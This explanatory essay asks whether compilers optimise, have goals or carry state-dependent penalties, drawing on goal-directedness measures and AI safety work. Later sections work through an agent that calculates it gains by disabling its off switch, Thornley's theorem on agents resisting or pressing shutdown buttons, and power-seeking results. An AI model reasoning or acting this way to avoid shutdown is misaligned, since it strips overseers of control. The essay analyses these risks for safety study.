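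Thompson's compiler cannot respond to such a check. Its hidden code looks for fixed patterns in the source it compiles, which creates a weakness that Wheeler calls "fragility". If a new version of the compiler's source no longer matches the pattern, the next compilation leaves the hidden code out, and it is lost permanently. An attacker can prepare for this by adding many patterns, but then it is the attacker who anticipates the changes, not the compiler.

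*Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes, claims that a colleague accidentally removed Thompson's version by rebuilding the compiler from assembly code, after noticing that it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. This story is second-hand, and Wheeler states that nobody ever detected the attack.

Thompson's compiler should probably count as a weak optimising system, because it counters only one kind of interference and has only one way of doing so. The builders, by contrast, can deal with a missing wall, a flooded foundation or a late delivery, even when nobody planned for it.

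### Objections to the definition

Researchers have not settled on Flint's test. Dovetail, a research group looking for a formal definition of optimisation, states in *Defining optimization* that none had yet been accepted, and the page still included that statement in 2026. An older proposal is that a system optimises for something if there is more of that thing than there would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were scrambled. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan has given several counterexamples.

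Filan's first example is a bottle cap. Without it, less water would stay in the bottle, so the cap is an optimiser under the older idea. It isn't one under Flint's definition, because a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to go back in. Filan's second example is the liver. A person whose liver stopped working would soon earn less, but nobody thinks the liver is trying to make money. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there may be no answer to which part does the optimising.

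This reply fits compilers fairly well. They do help make software faster, and when a new processor makes a cost table out of date, somebody eventually corrects it. But that system includes the compiler's programmers and users, so the reply doesn't settle whether the compiler itself is steering. *Discovering Agents* (2022) similarly criticises Flint's proposal for leaving open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment.

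Another of Filan's cases, from *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, works in the opposite direction. He imagines trying to win a game of Go without knowing that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan started to play badly or vanished, Shin would take over and do better. Filan's presence therefore makes his side less likely to win, so the older definition implies that he isn't trying to win. He thinks that Flint's definition handles this case correctly, though perhaps only if his opponent is weak enough for him to beat.

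Compilers can be in Filan's position. For some encryption routines, experts write assembly by hand that runs faster than anything GCC produces. If GCC failed on one of these routines and an expert stepped in, the program would speed up, even though GCC had not been working to slow it down. In a reply to Filan, a commenter argues that if Filan cared only about his side winning, failing to let Shin play would be a mistake. A simpler goal, such as winning by himself, would fit his behaviour better. By the same reasoning, a compiler's goal is efficient code that its own rules can reach.

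John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has objected that some optimisers don't move towards their answer. To minimise (x − 3)² + 1, a program can take the derivative, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x, which gives 3 in one step. The program has no earlier estimate that we could overwrite to see whether it recovers. One can reply that the computer still passes through a series of physical states on the way to the answer, but the states in which it holds the answer may have little in common with those in which it started.

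The objection matters here because much of a compiler works in one step. Constant folding, for example, replaces 4 + 5 with 9 without any intermediate values. Even instruction selection by dynamic programming, one of the clearest searches in a compiler, records each piece's best translation once and then relies on it. If we changed one of those records halfway through, every larger piece that used it would also be wrong. Flint's definition captures steering, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by optimisation.

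In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy raises the opposite worry, that the definition is too broad. Kosoy first points out that part of it is redundant, because a system that reaches its target from anywhere in the basin will also do so after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. The rest of the definition is the standard mathematical idea of an attractor, which covers bacteria spreading an infection and a planet undergoing runaway warming. Kosoy suggests that agency is optimisation plus learning, so that an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without being told in advance which one it is in.

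On Kosoy's view, a compiler would fall short of agency even if every one of its passes recovered perfectly from interference, because it never has to act to find out what it is dealing with. It receives each program as a complete text, along with settings that specify the processor. Its ability to handle a huge variety of programs is therefore not the flexibility that Kosoy has in mind, though it may look like it.

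### Does every program steer its hardware?

Some people deny that solving a problem really differs from steering the world. One commenter on Skalse's post argues that a solver running on a real computer is made of matter and has to rearrange some of it to produce an answer. On this view, the solver is a steering optimiser whose effects engineers have confined to a small area, and the danger is that they may fail to confine them. If the commenter is right, every compiler steers at least a few memory cells.

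Skalse anticipated the objection with his example of two linear-program solvers. Both rearrange their memory, but there is still an obvious difference, since only one resists being turned off. In the comments he grants that any search optimiser can be seen as a kind of steering optimiser, but he doubts that this is informative. He would rather examine in each case how far a system's effects reach outside it.

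Steering requires more than causing effects, as another commenter points out. A computer running a compiler warms the room slightly. If it were steering the room's temperature, it would do something different when somebody opened a window.

The discussion also describes a case where the leak could matter, in which a very capable program searches for whichever other program will answer a question soonest and judges candidates by their actual running time. The winner might be a program that first gets more hardware. This is a version of Bostrom's claim that a strong enough search can turn into steering. The suggested remedy is to score candidates with a fixed formula that estimates their speed, so that getting more hardware would not improve their scores.

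Compilers have always used this remedy because it is convenient. Buying a faster computer doesn't change the costs in a compiler's fixed table. Autotuners lack this protection because they time each candidate on a real machine, but they choose only among compiler settings, so they have few ways to affect anything else.

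## Does a deterministic program that always picks the cheapest option have a goal?

Such a program has a goal in a limited sense. If it reliably picks the cheapest option, we can predict its choices by assuming that it aims to do so, and on some accounts that is enough for it to have a goal. Other accounts also require the program to contain a representation of the goal, and parts of a compiler meet this requirement. Neither kind of account justifies attributing a further goal to the program, such as staying in use, although a compiler can look from the outside exactly as if it had one.

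### Why determinism doesn't matter

It is tempting to think that a program can't be pursuing anything if its input completely fixes its output. But perfect pursuit of a goal is usually deterministic. Take a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, in which a reward one step later counts for a fixed fraction of a reward now. Suppose that in some state, going left is worth 10 in total and going right is worth 7, assuming the best choices afterwards. A policy that goes left with probability p gets

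> 10p + 7(1 − p)

which is never more than 10. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the same holds in every state. If we pick one best action for each state and always take it, we have a deterministic policy that no random policy can beat.

This assumes that the policy can tell which state it is in. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that randomness can be useful when memory is limited, as in the puzzle of the absent-minded driver. The driver wants to take the second of two identical-looking exits, but can't remember whether the first has already gone by. In the usual version, the first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. A driver who always turns off gets 0, one who never turns off gets 1, and one who drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit gets 4/3 on average. The driver has the same goal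 under all three policies, and randomness helps only because the driver can't remember whether the first exit has passed.

A chess engine can play the same move every time it meets the same position and still play to win. A neural network that gives a probability to each possible move becomes deterministic if we always choose the most likely one. The superoptimiser STOKE makes random changes to programs, but if we fix the starting value of its random number generator, it makes the same changes on every run. It still searches for the same thing, so any goal it has does not come from the randomness.

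### Predicting a program from its purpose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to describe something in terms of goals. In his *intentional stance*, we predict what something will do by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. In his *physical stance*, we predict it from the laws of physics and how the thing is built. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that taking the intentional stance is a practical choice and implies nothing about what the thing really is.

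*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a thrown stone. Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, which we couldn't explain by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a program that plays Go, such as AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

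Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A *device* description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to achieve it. An observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them using Bayes' rule:

> P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

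They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons but made some mistakes. In the device descriptions, it reacted only to its last move and whatever was in the square in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

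| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as likely as the device description. The slow path also looks like an agent's, because a simple reactive device would rarely reach that balloon. The wall-follower looks like a device, but the calculation included only the four balloons as possible goals, not avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues argue that the simple rule for turning makes it unnecessary to describe the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls.

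Whether a compiler is better described by its rules or by a goal depends on which part of it we want to predict. The rule that replaces X − X with 0 is already as short as a description can get, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. For instruction selection, a list of the translations of every possible piece of code would be endless, but "it picks the translation with the lowest total cost" covers them all. The compiler as a whole falls between these two cases. "It wants low-cost code" predicts most of what it does, but to predict a mistake such as the longer version of `bar`, we would need to know LLVM's rule for negated numbers.

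Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a further technical difficulty. If a device description can be any program, it can include a general procedure for working out how to achieve a goal. "Add up the costs and output the cheapest translation" is then a device description, and it is hardly longer than the agent description. They suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to run, but then everything may look like an agent unless agent descriptions are penalised too. So whether instruction selection counts as an agent depends partly on which programs we allow as device descriptions.

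### A score for the cheapest of four

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how well one particular goal predicts a system's choices. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses.

To get predictions from a goal, we need to say how competently the system pursues it. MEG considers every level of competence, and at each level it assumes the most random behaviour that would achieve that much success. For a single choice, this gives each option d a probability that depends on its expected utility u(d), meaning how well it serves the goal on average:

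> p(d) = exp(β u(d)) / Σ exp(β u(d′))

The sum runs over all the options. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. For a choice among n options, the score is

> MEG = max over β of E[ln p(d) − ln(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does. The full definition adds up these terms over all the system's decisions.

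MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β also gives that move an 80% chance, and the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now take a compiler that has to choose between four translations of a piece of code, A, B, C and D, with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 5. It always picks A. If the candidate goal is low cost, the utility of each translation is minus its cost, and the predictions improve as β increases:

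| β | Predicted chance of A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.24 |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |

The compiler therefore scores ln 4 nats, the maximum for a choice among four options. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose instead that the candidate goal is sunshine tomorrow. None of the four translations affects the weather, so each gets a 25% chance whatever β is, and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect.

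The compiler's score of 1.39 is twice the perfect mouse's 0.69 because the compiler had four options and the mouse had two, so the compiler's choice gave us more evidence of a goal. The scores don't measure how strongly either one desires its goal. A hundred such choices by the compiler would score about 139. If A and B both had a cost of 1, the compiler's score would fall to ln 2, because either choice would serve the goal equally well.

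MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect when they placed an agent in a small grid and enlarged its target region from one square to four. The agent's goal-directedness score for reaching the region fell because success had become easier. But when they allowed other goals, the best score stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest squares of the region and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour better.

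The score also doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and working against it. A compiler that always picked D, the highest-cost translation, would also score 1.39 for low cost, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

### Low cost or staying installed?

Suppose a company is more likely to keep a compiler if its code runs fast. The chance that the company keeps it is 90% if the compiler picks A, 80% for B, 70% for C and 50% for D. We can try "stay installed" as the candidate goal, with a utility of 1 if the company keeps the compiler and 0 if it doesn't. A has the highest expected utility, so the predicted chance of A again approaches 100% as β grows. The compiler scores ln 4 for staying installed, the same as for low cost.

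The compiler's score for staying installed depends on how we describe its surroundings. The same compiler scores 0 if we leave out the link between speed and the company's decision, and the maximum if we include it. Someone who wanted to argue that compilers try to survive could therefore get a perfect score by adding that link to the diagram.

A theorem from MacDermott and colleagues shows that if a system's choice affects a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high on goal-directedness for the intermediate outcome as for the later one, provided we allow any utility function over each. The compiler affects its chances of staying installed only through the code's cost, so its score for staying installed can equal its score for cost but not exceed it. The same applies to real agents. If an agent steers towards an outcome next week and can affect it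 only through what happens tomorrow, it must score at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's.

To tell the two goals apart, we have to change something so that they predict different choices. The company could start keeping compilers that produce slow code and removing the others, or somebody could edit the cost table so that D has the lowest listed cost although A still runs fastest. The second change would separate a low cost in the table from a third possible goal, code that really is fast.

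| Change | Low table cost predicts | Fast code predicts | Staying installed predicts | The compiler picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A | A |
| Company keeps slow compilers | A | A | D | A |
| Cost table edited in favour of D | D | A | A | D |

Only low table cost predicts all three choices. The compiler follows the edited table even though this makes its code slower and the company more likely to remove it.

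The experiment is fair only if the system could have detected the change. A system with the goal of staying installed would also keep picking A if it had no information about the company's new policy. Putting the policy in a source code comment, for example, would not be enough, because a compiler's front end discards comments. *Discovering Agents* goes further and makes adapting to such changes part of the definition of an agent.

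Under the company's new policy, the compiler reliably picks the translation most likely to get it removed. Its ordinary MEG score for staying installed would still be ln 4, because its failure is as predictable as success would be. To tell failure from success, we would also have to look at the choices themselves or use the version of MEG that allows negative scores.

### Is this a fact about the compiler?

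If the score depends so heavily on how we draw the diagram, it may reflect the diagram more than the compiler. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures only express how well a formal model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard give an example in which the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. MEG gives a score of 0, but they object that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so every behaviour is as directed towards cheese as it could be. This objection doesn't seem very damaging. If four translations tie on the quantity a compiler minimises, its choice between them is no evidence of whether it has the goal of minimising that quantity, and 0 is a reasonable score for such a case.

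The point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a compiler might aim for low cost in every program, or only in programs under a million lines. If we have tested it only on short programs, both goals fit every choice it has made. More tests would help, but there will always be some finer distinction that they haven't covered.

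The reply is that MEG is explicitly relative. MacDermott and colleagues always measure a system against a named goal or set of outcomes, and they describe the score as the evidence that those outcomes provide. A train's speed is also relative, but everyone who measures it against the platform gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who accepts the four costs and the compiler's choices will calculate ln 4. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools if people make the assumptions clear. The remaining dispute is whether there is a further fact about which goal the compiler really has.

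MacDermott and colleagues themselves point out a more awkward problem, which is that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if we allow any utility function. Suppose a faulty compiler always picks C. It scores ln 4 for "output C", and also for "output code that costs exactly 3", because only C has that cost. For a single program, low cost explains the good compiler's choice no better than these goals explain the faulty one's. But when we move on to other programs, the goal of low cost keeps predicting the good compiler's choices, while we may need a new goal for each program to predict the faulty one's.

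McGregor and colleagues prove a more general result. They describe a system by a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, and show that every system fits at least one such description, though the description may be trivial. They also show that such a description can pick out a system uniquely if and only if the system is deterministic. The earlier argument about averages explains why. If tossing a coin between two outputs is optimal, always giving either one is just as good, so the goal can't single out the coin toss.

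Determinism therefore makes it easier to find some goal that fits a program perfectly, which is a reason to be less impressed when we find one. McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength that several descriptions can fit the same system, because they think of the intentional stance as something an observer chooses to take.

### Looking for the goal inside

Another approach is to examine the program's internal workings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because it makes behaviour the definition of agency. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related problem. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we are fairly sure that it wants food or safety. With a language model, we may know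 neither its beliefs nor its goals, and many combinations of the two will fit the same action.

A compiler that picks slow code might be aiming for fast code with a mistaken cost table, or for slow code with an accurate one. If we couldn't inspect the compiler, we might not be able to tell which, but in practice we can read the table.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal. It draws an analogy with honesty, where people are behaviourally honest if they tend to tell the truth and mechanistically honest if they value telling it. The definition doesn't depend on how far ahead the system looks. A short-sighted system and a far-sighted one might differ only in a number that sets how much the future counts, and the far-sighted one would be more dangerous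 but no more goal-directed.

Instruction selection by least total cost fits this definition well. The table of costs is the goal, the dynamic programming is the process, and a programmer can replace either one and keep the other. STOKE fits it too. The rule for X − X doesn't, because it has no parts we could separate this way. The patterns that Granlund and Kenner stored in GCC don't fit it either.

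*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that a system that behaves as if it had a goal will also contain one, at least if the goal is complicated enough and the system faces enough different situations. The paper leaves open how much optimisation a collection of rules of thumb can store. Compilers suggest that such rules can store a lot, since they handle an enormous variety of programs mostly by applying fixed rules, although people spent decades writing and correcting those rules.

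Finding a goal inside a trained neural network is much harder, because nobody wrote a table to look it up in. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The failure might partly reflect the classifiers they chose, although they tried both linear and non-linear ones.

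Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by examining a network as it worked. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The small network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but was poor at locating walls.

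This helps to separate mistaken beliefs from a missing goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Those moves look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map. Other results fit this explanation less well. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

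The experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the reconstructed map. Altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the alteration was made in all layers at once. A compiler passes this test easily. If we change the cost of one instruction, the instruction selector chooses differently, and we can trace the calculation from the cost table to the output.

Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such an internal representation should guide behaviour rationally and combine with other goals and with new knowledge. Psychologists use this to distinguish goals from habits. They teach a rat where to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had a goal, since a rat acting from habit would keep going there. The equivalent test for a compiler is to raise the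 cost of an instruction it often selects. Instruction selection passes this test, but GCC's stored patterns are more like habits because they don't change when the costs do.

The cost table also lets us combine goals. Suppose a compiler has three translations to choose from:

| Translation | Time | Size | Time + size |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| R | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A compiler optimising for speed picks P, and one optimising for small code picks Q. If the compiler instead minimises the sum of running time and code size, it picks R, which it would not have picked for either goal alone. Combining the outputs would not have produced R. Joining the first half of P to the second half of Q, for instance, probably wouldn't give a working program. Abel and Ho make the same point about a rat collecting pieces of cheese, where averaging two good routes can produce a bad one.

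By these tests, the parts of a compiler that compare costs do represent a goal. But Abel and Ho don't offer the two properties as a strict definition, and some researchers would say the goal belongs to someone other than the compiler. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which approaches agency through biology, contrasts machines, whose goals usually come from a designer or observer, with living things, which generate their own most basic goal of staying viable. On this view, low-cost code is the programmers' goal, and the compiler is only a means to it. A compiler does nothing to regain users who have stopped using it. Whose goal it is doesn't change which translation the compiler picks, but it does affect whether anything can go well or badly for the compiler itself.

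## What is a state-dependent penalty, and in what sense does a compiler lack one?

A state-dependent penalty is one that depends on a state the system's own earlier outputs can change. This is a working definition, since the term is not established. The delivery robot's penalty for an empty battery, described in the first section, is an example. Compilers have costs like this while they work on a program, but an ordinary compiler's objective includes no cost for what happens to the compiler itself, such as being switched off or replaced, and doesn't account for how one job might affect the next.

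### The two problems written out

If E(x) is the set of programs that keep the meaning of a program x, the compiler's ideal task from the first section is:

> choose y from E(x) to minimise c(y), then stop

Here c is the cost model.

An agent has a series of choices to make. At step t, the world is in some state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ and pays a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both. The problem is:

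> choose actions to minimise E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …]

E is the average over everything that might happen. A cost one step from now counts γ times as much as the same cost today, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Researchers call this a Markov decision process, and they often write it with rewards instead of costs, with a reward of 1 equal to a cost of −1.

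An agent has a state-dependent penalty if the penalty is larger in some states than in others and the agent's actions affect how likely it is to reach the states with larger penalties. The penalty can influence what the agent does now only if the discount factor γ is above 0, because otherwise the discounted sum ends after its first term.

The compiler's formula has one term and does not include s, so it cannot represent whether someone has stopped the compiler, bought a competitor's or complained about the output. When the company in the previous section started removing compilers that produced fast code, the compiler kept picking the fast translation, because the company's policy was not an input to c.

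### A shutdown penalty that nobody wrote down

An agent can have a strong reason to avoid shutdown even if shutdown is not part of its objective. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a model of this that is simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it works and nothing when it is off. After each step of work, there is a 10% chance that people will shut it down for good. The agent can instead spend a step disabling the off switch, which earns nothing but immediately and permanently removes the risk. The discount factor is 0.9.

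If the agent simply keeps working, its chance of still being on falls by a factor of 0.9 with each step, and so does the weight of whatever it earns. The total is

> 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

If it disables the switch first, it gets

> 0 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9

So disabling the switch is better. We only need to compare these two plans because the agent faces the same choice after every step it survives. If disabling the switch isn't worth it at the start, it won't become worth it later.

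People gave this agent a reward of 1 per step of work and nothing else. The penalty for shutdown is the future reward the agent would lose. An agent that is still on at the next step can expect 5.26 from then onwards, which is worth 0.9 × 5.26, or about 4.74, now. An agent that is off can expect 0. Shutdown therefore lowers the present value of the agent's expected reward by about 4.74, although that number appears nowhere in its objective.

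The size of this penalty depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Keep working | Disable the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1 |
| About 0.76 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 99 |

The two totals are equal when 0.9γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0, which gives a break-even point of γ ≈ 0.76. The agent leaves the switch alone when γ is below this value.

The risk of shutdown works like a second discount. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of an idealised learning agent, argues that a constant chance of surviving each cycle justifies discounting the future by that chance. Here the two factors of 0.9 multiply to give 0.81, and disabling the switch removes the one that comes from the risk of shutdown.

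If we reversed the sign, so that the agent lost 1 for every step it was on and nothing when it was off, it would gain by causing a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a general result of this kind, proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to stop people from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it.

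Most of the six are standard assumptions about rational choice, such as transitive preferences. The last is that the agent cares only about what happens next, not about whether it has tampered with the button. The agent above meets that condition, because it loses a step's earnings by disabling the switch but receives no separate penalty for tampering. Thorstad's reply to Thornley starts from the difference between conditional and unconditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep working but prefer to stop if asked.

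### Systems that count only one step

An agent with a discount factor of 0 never disables the switch in this example, however good it is at its job. If it earned 1,000 per step instead of 1, it would compare 1,000 for doing its job with 0 for disabling the switch. Researchers call such a system *myopic*. A compiler resembles one if we treat each compilation as a single step.

Another way to shorten an agent's horizon is to count a fixed number of steps equally and ignore the rest. For the agent above, the totals would be:

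| Steps counted | Keep working | Disable the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.69 | 5 |

An agent with a five-step horizon leaves the switch alone, but one with a six-step horizon disables it. So the horizon doesn't have to be very long for an agent to disable the switch, although the exact number of steps depends on the risk of shutdown and what the agent gives up to remove that risk.

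*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) calls this a constant horizon and gives an example of its drawback. An agent that counts only two steps always puts off the move it needs to make, so it receives no reward. An agent with ordinary discounting can avoid this.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a simulation that varied the discount factor in steps of 0.1. At 0.4 and below, the agent took a small immediate reward every time and earned 792 in total. At 0.6 and above, it followed a far-sighted policy and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it sometimes switched between the two. The simulation illustrates how sharply behaviour can change when only the discount factor changes, though it did not involve shutdown.

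It also suggests why people might not want myopic agents, since the myopic policy earned less than a fortieth as much. A compiler doesn't face this trade-off, at least in ordinary use, because translating one program well doesn't usually require translating another worse.

Designing a system to consider one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it will. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a possible failure in Arbital's *Optimization and goals*. He imagines a system with two trained parts. One uses the system's memory to pick the action the user would approve of most at that moment. The other updates the memory. Training adjusts both parts to increase total approval over time.

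The part of the system that picks actions can't plan, because it only matches each memory to an action. But the best thing to remember depends on what will be useful later, so training favours a memory process that predicts this. A false memory can then serve as a plan. Suppose the memory falsely records that the user asked for a note of some fact. The system writes the note and loses some approval because nobody asked for it, but gains more later because the note helps it answer questions.

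Christiano thinks a weak memory component wouldn't do this, but a powerful one might. His case is a thought experiment, which leaves open whether training gives systems such penalties. A compiler with handwritten passes doesn't have this problem, because nobody trains it to store information for later jobs.

### Costs that depend on state within a compilation

It is tempting to summarise all this by claiming that compilers have no state-dependent penalties. Register allocation is enough to refute that.

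Suppose a program needs the value of `x * 7` near the start and again near the end. The compiler can have the program compute it twice, at 2 units of time each, or compute it once and keep it in a register. Keeping it saves 2 units if a register is free. But if the code in between needs every register, the compiler has to move something to memory and load it back, which is called a *spill*. If a spill takes 5 units, saving the multiplication makes the program slower. The time the later code takes depends on how many registers are already in use, which the compiler's earlier choice affects. Compiler engineers call the demand for registers *register pressure*.

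The passes depend on each other in the same way. We can write one compilation as a series of states, where s₀ is the program in its original form and each pass turns one state into the next:

> s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ = y, with cost c(sₙ) at the end

This has the same form as the agent's problem, with a limited number of steps and a single cost at the end. The order of the steps can matter, as it did for the function `bar`.

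So a compilation can have state, consequences and a horizon of dozens of steps. But every state is a version of the program being compiled, and none represents the compiler being off. A compiler could therefore search through every possible order of its passes and never find a plan for protecting itself.

Suppose we add a 10% chance after each pass that the user interrupts the compiler and keeps whatever it has produced so far. It would then be best to run the most valuable passes early. No pass affects the chance of an interruption, so there would be nothing to gain from resisting one. The compiler would account for the risk of shutdown much as a shopkeeper plans around closing time.

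### Compilers that react to their own output

Some compilers also respond to what their earlier output did. In *profile-guided optimisation*, the compiler first builds the program with counters in it. People run that version on typical inputs, and the counters record how often each part of the code runs. The compiler then builds the program again, using the counts from this first build to decide, for example, which calls to inline.

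A *just-in-time compiler* works while the program is running. The program might begin with a slow version of each function, and the compiler produces a faster one for any function that runs often enough. If every input so far has been a whole number, the fast version may handle only whole numbers, with a check for any other input. When the check fails, the program falls back to slower code, and the compiler may produce another fast version.

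Suppose a general version of a function takes 3 units of time per call and a specialised one takes 1, but an unexpected input forces the specialised version into a fallback that takes 100. If the first unexpected input arrives after 20 calls, the specialised version will have taken 120 units and the general one would have taken 60. If it arrives after 1,000 calls, the totals are 1,100 and 3,000. The time lost to an unexpected input therefore depends on which version the compiler produced earlier, so this is a state-dependent penalty that extends beyond a single compilation.

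A compiler can react to the effects of an earlier output without having chosen that output for its effects. An ordinary profile-guided compiler does not shape its first version to get a better score on the second. Suppose one did, and its objective were the second version's estimated running time, calculated by multiplying the time each piece of code takes by the number of times the counters recorded it running. If the first version stopped immediately, the counts would be close to zero, and so would the estimate for the second version. Real compilers don't do this because they build the first version by fixed rules, and because a program that stopped immediately wouldn't do what the source code specifies.

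Just-in-time compilers come closer to looking ahead, since compiling a function is worthwhile only if the program will use it again. Engineers usually account for this in advance by setting a threshold, such as a number of calls, and the compiler checks whether the function has reached it. A more sophisticated version could predict future calls and explicitly weigh compilation time against the time saved, but its objective would still concern the program's running time. If the user closed the program, the prediction would be wrong, but the objective would contain no penalty for the closure.

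An ordinary compiler gives no weight to costs that arise after the current job. Compilers that use feedback may give some weight to later costs, but those are the program's costs, and none depends on whether people keep the compiler switched on, keep using it or like it.

### A thermostat has one too

A system can have a state-dependent penalty without being worrying. A thermostat meets the definition, but it doesn't stop anyone from unplugging it. We can write its penalty as (T − 20)², where T is the room's temperature in degrees. This penalty depends on the state, and the thermostat changes the state by turning on the heating.

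Even a controller that plans a whole day ahead, heating the house at night when electricity is cheap, has no reason to interfere with its plug. It has state-dependent costs and foresight, but it can only switch the heating on and off, and neither action changes the chance that someone will unplug it.

In the shutdown example, by contrast, the agent could remove the risk, and its calculation included the effect of doing so. Without that action, the agent would still value being on at 5.26 and being off at 0, but it would behave exactly like an agent that was indifferent to shutdown. Good behaviour alone therefore can't establish that a system has no such penalty, because the system may just have lacked the opportunity to act on one.

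### How many objectives favour staying on?

The shutdown example used only one reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the environment stays fixed and the reward varies.

A version of the Pac-Man example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea. The game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player immediately, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, death is best in two and surviving is best in four. Surviving is best more often because two of the three endings require it, even if survival has no value of its own.

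Turner and colleagues turned this kind of counting into theorems about Markov decision processes with finitely many states. They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

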